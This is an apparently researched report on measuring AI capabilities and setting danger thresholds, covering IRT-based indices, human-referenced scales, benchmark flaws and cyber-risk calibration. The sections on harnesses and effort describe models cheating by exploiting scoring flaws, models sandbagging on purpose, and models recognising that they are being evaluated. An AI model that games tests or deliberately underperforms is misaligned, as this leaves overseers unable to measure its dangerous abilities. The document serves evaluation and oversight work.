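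Zhou and colleagues wanted level 4 in logic to be comparable with level 4 in chemistry, so they chose rarity among people as the common unit. For the knowledge rubrics, they thought of levels 1 to 5 as elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, they concluded that roughly one person in $10^{\ell-1}$ could answer a question of level $\ell$, and they extended this rule of thumb to the other rubrics.

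They also give a formal version. If $q$ is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, its level is the smallest $\ell$ for which

$$1 - (1 - q)^{10^{\ell}} \geq 0.95$$

In words, a random sample of $10^\ell$ people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who gets the question right. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", which can't be right, because larger samples are more likely to include such a person.) Solving for $q$ gives the meaning of each level:

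| Level | Share of people who would answer correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Less than 0.03% |

By this rule, between one person in 330 and one in 3,300 could answer a level-4 question. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their approach from ranking a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. The calculation is different, but it still defines difficulty by what people can do. The rubric for length depends on human performance even more directly, since it uses the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, which is close to the unit of METR's time horizon.

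So ADeLe is only partly a model-centric scale, because its levels are still defined by comparison with people, even though the model's score is not. The comparison is easier to overlook there, and it rests on less evidence than METR's. METR times people on many of its tasks, while ADeLe's levels rest on education statistics and raters' judgement, and nobody has specified which people the samples come from. Recalibrating the levels to the world population would at least specify the population.

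The human reference makes the levels easier to explain than an index score. The levels also seem to track difficulty for models reasonably well. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where a given demand was the highest, or tied for highest, success fell as that demand rose for 17 of the 18 rubrics. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few of the questions tested properly. But tasks that few people can do aren't always hard for a machine. For example, any calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which very few people can do in their heads.

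### Above level 5

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the *Nature* paper's conclusion that the method addresses "saturation and overfitting to specific populations of benchmarks and AI systems". The method does address overfitting, but saturation is harder to escape because a scale without an upper limit is of little use if the questions stop at 5.

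Several models in the study already had abilities above 5. If a model answers 90% of level-3 questions and 70% of level-5 questions correctly, extending the curve puts its ability at about 6.3, but the battery has no level-6 questions to check this against. To constrain such estimates, Zhou and colleagues added an invented data point, at which every model scores 0% at level 20, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. As with perfect scores in IRT, if a model answered everything correctly, steep curves with abilities of 7 and 18 would fit equally well.

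The strongest model in the study was o1. GPT-6 Astra scores about 24 points higher on the Epoch index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On the original questions, current models would probably get high scores whose exact values depended mostly on the shape of the curve.

Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the 5+ questions into levels from 5 to 10+, without changing the lower levels. This would work as long as raters could tell a level 7 question from a level 8 one. Their human raters already had trouble with questions beyond their own expertise, and machine raters may also struggle with questions that are too hard for them. Another problem is that level 10 is defined using a sample of 10 billion people, which is more than are alive. A scale based on rarity among people can measure some way above the best experts, but it has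 an upper limit.

### Specialists, tools and whole jobs

The knowledge rubrics are so broad that they can miss a dangerous speciality, just as a general index can. One rubric covers physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy, earth sciences and ecology. Computer security falls under formal sciences, along with statistics and pure maths. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add rubrics, including ones for safety. A rubric for virology or for exploiting software would be the obvious remedy, though each would need its own questions and checks.

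The profiles also describe models without tools, under particular settings. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at low reasoning effort and limited the models that don't reason at length to 2,000 tokens per answer, so the profiles probably underestimate some abilities. A search engine could make up for missing knowledge and a calculator for weak arithmetic. Testers could rerun the whole battery on an agent with its tools, and the profile would then describe the agent. But the battery consists of self-contained text questions, and they acknowledge that few of these require interaction or a change of plan, so an agent with an excellent profile might still fail partway through a long attack.

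Prunty and colleagues took the approach closer to real work. They chose 18 different capabilities in four groups: memory, control of one's own attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They left out specialist skills because, they argue, an employer can assume that any adult applicant has the basic capacities but can't assume the same of an AI system. They set the levels "guided intuitively" by the share of people who would have each capability, so their scale has the same human basis as ADeLe's. They profiled six AI systems, and 410 employees in six occupational fields rated how important each capability was to their work.

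Ideally, the employees would have rated the demand level of each task. Prunty and colleagues judged this impractical because employees would have to rate many examples of every activity, and most jobs have no suitable collection of examples. Instead, they combined each system's levels with the importance ratings to score how well it suits the work. They note that this score doesn't show whether a system meets a required level, and they recommend it only for choosing what to try first.

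That is sensible for an employer, who can run a pilot and stop it if the system does badly, but it would not be enough for a danger threshold. A capability can be very important to a task that needs only a little of it, and a high score can't show whether the system has enough. The study also found that different kinds of work had very similar requirements. If the same is true of harmful work, a profile of general capabilities would barely distinguish a model that can help with an attack from one that is only good at office work.

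## Checking that the scale measures what it claims

A capability scale gives every model a number, whether or not it reflects the ability the threshold concerns. Test designers call this problem construct validity. Six checks can expose a bad scale before anyone sets a threshold on it. For the most part, the first four need only published scores and questions, while the last two need details of how testers ran the model and how it behaved.

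### Is one number enough?

An index treats all of a model's results as products of a single ability. If that is right, the index should predict a model's score on any benchmark with a known difficulty and slope, and the errors should look random. The check fails if the errors follow a pattern, for example if one company's models consistently score higher than predicted on coding tests.

Ho and colleagues ran this check on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, so the predictions explained about 71% of the variation between models. It rose to 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The remaining errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the picture-recognition test, Gemini models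 scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Greg Burnham looked at the pattern more closely in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability would. The second captured barely more than it would have in random data. Its value was high for models that are good at operating computers but poor at understanding video and at very hard maths. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

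This is weak evidence on its own, partly because Burnham had to fill in missing scores from similar models. But the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with Epoch's separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than on the general index and lower in maths, though the gap in maths was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

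Burnham describes two worlds that could produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. This matters for a danger threshold because, in a contingent world, someone could train a model heavily on hacking or virology while barely changing its general index.

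Counting components doesn't settle how much an index leaves out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found one dominant factor, using 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings). Zhu then hid four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, one at a time, and predicted each from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. When Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees, the plain average predicted better than the three factors, although those methods fitted the data worse.

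Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at everything. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 75% to 60%, though the interval for that drop includes zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a steeper fall over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the four models released after reasoning models arrived. With so few models, this is weak evidence. Still, the models near a danger threshold will mostly be recent ones released close together, and an index probably separates those less well than it separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.

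A single number is therefore nearly enough to rank models overall, but it can miss the skill that a danger threshold concerns. Time horizons also reduce a model to one number, so they have the same problem.

### What happens when people join the scale

The assumption of a single ability fails much more clearly when people take the same tests as models. In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' scale as though each group were a model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. The lab got a sensible order by dropping eight benchmarks, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and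 experts in the relevant field at 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dropping the tests that don't fit hides a logical problem. On a single scale, a test-taker with more ability should do better on every benchmark, but no single ordering of people and models fits the results on both VPCT and GPQA Diamond. Three untrained volunteers got essentially everything right on VPCT, a test of visual physics that is hard for many models. People with or studying for PhDs in other fields score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models score about 95%.

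The lab's follow-up in September 2026 gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. If model or human group $m$ has abilities $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$, its expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} \,-\, d_b\right)}}$$

Here $c_b$ is the score from pure guessing (25% on a test with four options), $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark draws on ability $k$, and $d_b$ is the level the weighted abilities must reach for a score halfway between guessing and perfect. The lab fixes $c_b$ in advance and estimates the others in the fit. The fit uses no definitions of the four abilities, so the lab named each one afterwards, based on the benchmarks that draw almost entirely on it.

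| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, and VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
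| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Unknown, because no leading model has taken the tests that define it best |

On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scores 81% and PhD-level chemists score 43%. The lab thinks the model's lead reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science, so these scores are a weak basis for a danger threshold.

The fit has little data from which to estimate four abilities. Only 6% of the table has scores, compared with about a fifth in the table used by Ho and colleagues, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the lab ran the fit repeatedly with no further assumptions, the runs produced two different sets of abilities. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is a fixed ordering of people, in which experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability and a committee is at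 least as good as one of its members. The second is a weak expectation that each release in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, improves on the last, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap between releases. The scores can override the second assumption but not the first.

With both assumptions in place, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but runs with three abilities still disagreed. The four-ability fit also predicted scores that the lab had held back far better than the one-ability fit did, by about 1,000 units of log probability, with a standard error of 33. It beat a four-ability fit without the assumptions by only 107, so most of the improvement comes from the extra abilities. Some of it probably comes from the people in the data, whom a single scale fits especially badly, so the gain for models alone may be smaller.

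The ten runs still differed in where they placed the human groups, with two versions that explain the scores equally well. Four runs placed the groups 2.7 units lower on average in agentic capabilities, and 0.7 units higher in fluid intelligence, than the other six did. On a benchmark that gives agentic capabilities a weight of 1, a 2.7-unit shift could cut an expected score from 94% to 50% (ignoring guesses). In the six runs, the best models have just reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks and should pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the other four, the best models will soon have passed every human group on those tasks but are still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

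The positions of the leading models were the same in all ten runs. This is a good argument for model-centric scales, because the data here can't determine where the human yardstick falls. A regulator who set a threshold at "as good as a committee of experts" would get one of two dates depending on the run, but would get the same date in every run with a threshold at a fixed level of agentic ability. Better human data might remove the ambiguity. In the March study, most human groups had only two to four scores each, from studies with very different sample sizes, time limits and tools.

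The lab's formula also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which was an open question for demand profiles too. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the fit did not converge. That failure reflects the shortage of data in the table more than whether abilities can really replace one another.

### Do questions behave alike for every developer?

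Two models of equal ability should have the same chance of answering any question correctly, whoever built them. If they don't, the question depends on something besides the ability the scale is meant to measure, and the scale may favour one company's models. Test designers call this differential item functioning, and they developed checks for it to find exam questions that are unfair to one group of pupils.

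Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied it to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They chose HarmBench because models pass over 90% of the prompts in three similar datasets, which leaves too little variation to study. They estimated how strongly each of 81 models tends to refuse and sorted the models into three bands. They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on each prompt, matching them by band. To decide how big a gap should count, they simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the companies didn't differ.

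On 13 of the 398 prompts, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score behaved differently. The researchers then gave each model three scores, one for direct requests, one for requests set inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When models were matched on these scores, they still behaved differently on only one prompt. Most likely, the single score had combined different behaviours. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text, for example, depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training.

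The scores supported the same conclusion without any information about developers. Stewart and colleagues fitted IRT models to most of the results and predicted the rest. Their best model with one ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and a model with three abilities gave them 77%. Separating direct requests from scenarios improved the predictions even after they removed the copyright prompts.

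The fall from 13 prompts to one doesn't prove that the two companies' models behave alike, because the narrower scores use the same prompts the check is testing and can hide a real difference between developers. When the researchers grouped prompts by subject instead, two in the cybercrime group still differed. Either way, the effect on the overall score is small. Even if the companies' models had behaved in completely opposite ways on all 13 prompts, their average scores would differ by only about three percentage points.

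HarmBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so none of this is direct evidence about dangerous ability. The same check would work on questions about hacking or biology. It is as necessary for a time horizon as for an index, because tasks that take people equally long may suit one company's training better than another's. But few models are near a danger threshold, so the check is weakest there, where a regulator would most want it.

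### Is there enough hard material at the frontier?

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range of ability. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of maths problems, shows how quickly models can cross that range. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared it saturated.

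The obvious remedy is to add harder benchmarks early, but a scale can't place them accurately until some models do well on them. Suppose that testers have tried a new benchmark only on a model with an ECI of 150, which scored 2%. The logistic curve then gives

$$a\,(D - 150) = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9$$

where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. A slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, would put the difficulty at about 169. A slope of 0.08, like WeirdML's, would put it at about 199. One score can't show which is right, and more scores near zero hardly help.

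Such scores also tend to push the difficulty estimate too high, and Ho and colleagues suspect this has happened on their scale. If several models of quite different ability all score between 0% and 3%, ability appears to have almost no effect on the score. A curve with a gentle slope and a very high difficulty fits those scores well, even if the true curve is about to rise sharply.

An error in the benchmark's estimated difficulty then carries over to the models' estimated abilities. If the next model scores 50%, that result alone implies an ability of 169 or 199, depending on the difficulty estimated in the fit. Its results on other benchmarks will pull the estimate towards a sensible value, but there may be few other tests that the strongest models haven't already saturated. Intervals that widen towards the top of the scale are the sign of this problem. Epoch AI's intervals do widen there,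 although distance from the anchor models explains part of that.

Epoch AI's staff profile *Alexander Barry* describes a report of 4 November 2026 on the index's move to a Bayesian fit, which gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates". A better method can estimate the uncertainty more accurately, but reducing it requires more results from hard tests.

Human-indexed measures also have too few long tasks, and adding one takes more work than it does for a model-centric scale, which needs only the task and a reliable way to score it. A human-indexed measure also needs a person to do the task so that it can be timed.

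### Are the tests themselves sound?

Reliable scoring is difficult. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard measure of coding ability for well over a year. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those 138 problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

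That is roughly 82 bad problems out of 500. The true total could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362, although problems that models usually solve are less likely to have this fault. A model that solved every sound problem and failed those 82 would score about 84%, so the bad problems would limit the ability the scale could measure. If the benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a score of 84% would place the model at about 156, however good it was at coding. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, because the model might have memorised what the flawed tests accept.

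Epoch also found errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. The second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Anyone who had used the old scores to judge how far models were from research-level maths was relying partly on mistakes in the questions or answers.

IRT can find some faulty questions with little effort. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its fitted slope is negative, and the answer key is probably wrong. But if every model fails because the test rejects correct answers, the question looks extremely hard. Broken questions therefore tend to collect at the top of the scale, next to the hard questions that a danger threshold depends on. So somebody has to read the questions that no model solves, as OpenAI did.

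Such errors rarely change the order of the models, but they can change the measured values. Zhu mentions a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A regulator with a fixed threshold could not accept that shift, even though a buyer who wants the best model could. Human-indexed measures have the same problem, since a task with a broken test is no use for estimating a time horizon either.

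### Does the harness decide the score?

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, that gap would correspond to about 30 ECI points, or more than two years of progress at the current pace. This figure is only illustrative because one score is so close to 100%, but even a much smaller gap could determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

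ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, which is right for a leaderboard. For a danger threshold, the higher figure is more relevant, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best. Similarly, when choosing data for an index, Ho and colleagues left out the many agent harnesses tuned for SWE-bench Verified, since a heavily optimised result would give a misleading picture of a model's general ability. Someone measuring danger would want those results. Evaluators can therefore check a model by running it with at least two good harnesses and seeing whether it stays on the same side of the threshold.

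Testers must also decide what counts as a success. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it passes without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

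The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 25. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. By their conversion, a 25-fold difference corresponds to about 0.87 units on their scale, or 21 ECI points, which is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They fitted the conversion to much shorter horizons, so it may not hold for horizons this long, but it gives an idea of how much one scoring rule can affect the result.

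When a model passes by tampering with the scoring, neither counting the run as a success nor counting it as a failure is clearly correct. The model hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success overstates its ability at that task. But counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because nobody knows whether the model could have done the work honestly. In a test of hacking, finding a way round the scoring may even be part of the skill being tested. The sensible practice is to publish the scores under each way of counting, as METR did, and to treat the result as uncertain if those scores fall on both sides of a threshold. Neither kind of scale has an advantage here, since the clearest example of a harness effect comes from a model-centric benchmark and the clearest example of a cheating effect comes from a human-indexed one.

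### Did the model try?

Every scale in this field assumes that the model did its best. The IRT formula has terms for ability and difficulty but none for effort, so it treats a deliberate wrong answer the same as an honest mistake. Demand profiles and end-to-end tests cannot distinguish the two either.

Even modest deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, can make a model look much less capable than it is. Suppose a model with a true ECI of 155 deliberately gives wrong answers to one in five of the questions it would otherwise get right. Its expected score would fall from 88% to 71% on ARC-AGI, equivalent to an ECI of about 150, and from 68% to 55% on WeirdML, equivalent to about 148. The model would appear five to seven points weaker than it is, or about five or six months behind. It would need to underperform even less on an end-to-end test, where abandoning one essential step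 would make the whole attack fail.

Researchers have found that advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some models mention in their written reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. In experiments, some have also given wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging, when a high score would have led to an outcome their instructions told them to avoid. Most of these experiments gave the model an obvious motive, so they show that sandbagging is possible but not how often it happens in real tests of dangerous ability. A model that recognises tests could also score too low because it behaves more cautiously in them, without any plan to hide what it can do.

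The statistical check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues works mainly when a model underperforms selectively. Testers can also look for a sudden jump in the score after a little extra training on the task, a score below that of a weaker predecessor, or signs in the model's reasoning that it held back. Finding no evidence with any of these methods makes sandbagging less likely, though a capable model might have avoided leaving any.

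A model that succeeds without cheating has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too. A regulator who has ruled out cheating can therefore rely on a high score much more than on a low one. To declare a model safely below a threshold, a developer needs separate evidence that the model tried.

Model-centric scales have an extra weakness here because they estimate question difficulty from the models' answers. If several models held back on the same hacking questions, those questions would look harder than they are, and a model that did not hold back and solved them would look stronger than it is. METR's human times don't change when a model underperforms, although that model's time horizon does. But a comparison with people also assumes that the people tried their best.

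## Setting a danger threshold on the scale

A regulator can't tell from a model's score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) whether criminals could use it to shut down a hospital. Equal increases in score may not mean equal increases in harm, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that this is often unclear even for benchmarks built to test safety. To set a danger threshold, regulators need to link scores to harm. They could match scores to results on a threat test, compare new models with one that has already been judged, ask experts to estimate the harm, or rate what an attack requires.

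### Matching scores to a threat test

The most direct method is to run several models through an end-to-end test, plot each model's completion rate against its index score, and fit a logistic curve. The regulator decides what completion rate is too high and uses the curve to find the corresponding index score, which becomes the threshold. After that, most new models need only an index score, and testers can save the expensive end-to-end test for models near the threshold.

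The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, gives enough data to try this. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.6 and finished none of its 10 runs. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.6 and finished 3 of 10. A logistic curve never reaches exactly zero, so suppose that Opus 4.6 would finish 5% of its runs in the long term. The curve through the two points is then

$$P(\text{finish}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.70\,(\text{ECI} - 159.8)}}$$

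A model with an ECI of 159.8 should finish half its runs. A regulator who thought a 10% completion rate was too high would set the threshold at 156.7.

These numbers look much more precise than they are. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs, so its true completion rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives it 2 completions out of 10 instead of 3, citing OpenAI's report on the model. The table shows where the halfway point would fall under different assumptions.

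| GPT-5.5's true completion rate | Halfway point if Opus 4.6's true rate is 1% | Halfway point if Opus 4.6's true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 162.5 | 180.3 |
| 20% | 159.9 | 161.3 |
| 30% | 159.3 | 159.8 |
| 65% | 158.2 | 158.1 |

The lowest and highest values are 22 points apart, or more than a year and a half of progress at the current pace. The index scores of models at this level are also uncertain, with 90% intervals four to six points wide, and these two models are only three points apart.

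Two models are also too few to show whether the method works. A logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its midpoint, so it can pass exactly through any two points, even if general capability has nothing to do with hacking. A third model could test the curve. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, which corresponds to an ECI of about 160.4 on this curve. But ten runs are again so few that any ECI from 158.3 to 162.7 would be consistent with that result, so the test needs more runs per model as well as more models.

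Even a well-tested curve would apply only to one set of conditions. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when AISI raised the budget on this range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget would therefore reach a given completion rate at a lower index score. The range also has no defenders, so the curve links the index to success on an undefended network, which falls short of causing harm.

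Anterola and colleagues would set the lowest cyber threshold on the range itself, without an index. A model would need extra safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, with the budget, software and number of runs fixed in advance. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But one completion always puts the lower end above zero (at 0.25% for 1 completion in 10 runs), so a single lucky run is still enough. A model with a true rate of 1% would trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests, so the number of runs largely determines the threshold. Requiring the lower end to exceed some small positive rate, such as 2%, would fix this.

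The same approach could work in biology. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on past human trials to predict, from a new AI model's benchmark scores, how much it would help someone cause harm. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. But each trial takes months and adds only one or a few data points. The trial by Hong and colleagues also let participants use several AI models at once, so it can't show how the benefit varies with a model's score.

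### An index for one kind of danger

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) introduced a cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks with a modified version of the ECI's method. Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The index helped settle a dispute over whether the two models were about equally good at hacking, as some commentators had said. Epoch found that some of the published tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that many of the others were nearly saturated. On newer and harder benchmarks, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was clearly better than GPT-5.5. A general index would have revealed that gap only if Mythos Preview had been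 similarly far ahead in everything else.

The cyber index is narrower than its name suggests, because most of its benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Finding new flaws matters just as much to an attacker, but Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Evidence from real software of how well models do this is mixed. In May, serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so greater spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

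Calibrating the cyber index by using it to predict success on The Last Ones would be partly circular, because AISI's ranges, including that test, are among the index's inputs. Epoch could refit the index without the ranges, but that might shrink Mythos Preview's lead, because the ranges are among the four benchmarks that contributed most to that lead.

A cyber index is still a better choice than the general index for a hacking threshold, because it responds to the relevant skill. But it has fewer benchmarks, and companies run several of them privately, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. Some of the benchmarks also give the model only one attempt, while others accept any success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Attackers can retry, so a threshold should probably use scores from repeated attempts, but it shouldn't mix them with single-attempt scores.

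### Comparing with a model already judged

A regulator can avoid estimating harm by starting from a model that has already passed a full safety assessment. Testers run the new model on the same benchmarks, and if it isn't more capable than this reference model, it is considered safe too. The EU uses a version of this method in the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the European Commission, that chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

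Companies that sign the Code must normally have independent evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can skip this by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based on benchmark performance and other characteristics, such as architecture. Companies can also be exempt from publishing summaries of a model's safety documents if the model is similarly safe or safer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

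This works best for minor updates and smaller versions of existing models. Suppose the new model and the reference each have an ECI interval six points wide, with independent errors. The new model would have to score about four points below the reference before testers could be 95% confident that it was no more capable. The gap can be smaller if the two models share some of their error, but few flagship models would score low enough to qualify.

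Small allowances can also add up. If each new model may score two points above its reference and then become the reference for the next, five releases raise the limit by 10 points. A model should therefore serve as a reference only if it went through the full assessment itself. The assessment can go out of date, too. The absence of a known disaster is good evidence that a model is safe only if people who wanted to misuse it had access and tried.

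A safe reference shows where danger hasn't yet begun, so a regulator looking for the threshold also needs an unsafe one. OpenAI's decisions provide both. By Anterola and colleagues' account, OpenAI presents its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out the Critical level. It later judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The two models' ECI scores are 158.6 and 167, so OpenAI's line falls within a range of about 8 points, or about seven months of progress. This range is a useful cross-check on the curve from The Last Ones, but it reflects OpenAI's judgement, and a regulator might draw the line elsewhere.

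Comparing models across companies is harder. A company usually has the necessary information only about its own models, as the encyclopedia article also notes. A public index can compare the models' capabilities but not their architecture or safeguards.

### Estimating the harm step by step

A quantitative risk model breaks a scenario into parts, estimates each part with and without AI, and multiplies them together. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed such models for cyberattacks. Expected annual harm is

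$$H = N \times k \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $k$ is how many attacks each attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attack succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. $P$ is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, given success in the steps before it.

SaferAI first tried to link benchmark results to a single step in an attack. In Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), that step was creating and deploying malware in a criminal attack on a large American company. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. For each task, they asked security experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed if it were the hardest one their AI model could solve. Experts spent 15 minutes on each task, giving an estimate, discussing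 it with others and revising it.

Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. A regulator could use these estimates to set a threshold. If it allowed harm to increase by at most 50%, and nothing else in the scenario changed, the success rate could rise from 25% to 37.5%. The threshold would then lie between the models of early 2025 and a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

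The estimates come from very few people. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what was being asked. The method also still uses a human yardstick, because the researchers ranked the tasks by how quickly the fastest human team had solved them. But the human times only put the tasks in order, which IRT difficulties could also do. A benchmark's curve could then convert an index score into the tasks a model would probably solve. The experts would still need to see actual tasks, because they couldn't judge what criminals could do with a model from a score of 160 alone.

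The full version came in December 2025 with Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to state espionage. In seven of them, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of how the researchers produced the estimates.

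Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total harm estimated by the humans could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and a threshold based on them could be wrong by a factor of ten even if everyone accepted the scenarios.

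Multiplication makes such errors worse. If four factors are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 16. Independent errors would usually cancel partly, but an expert who overestimates AI at one step will probably do so at others. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

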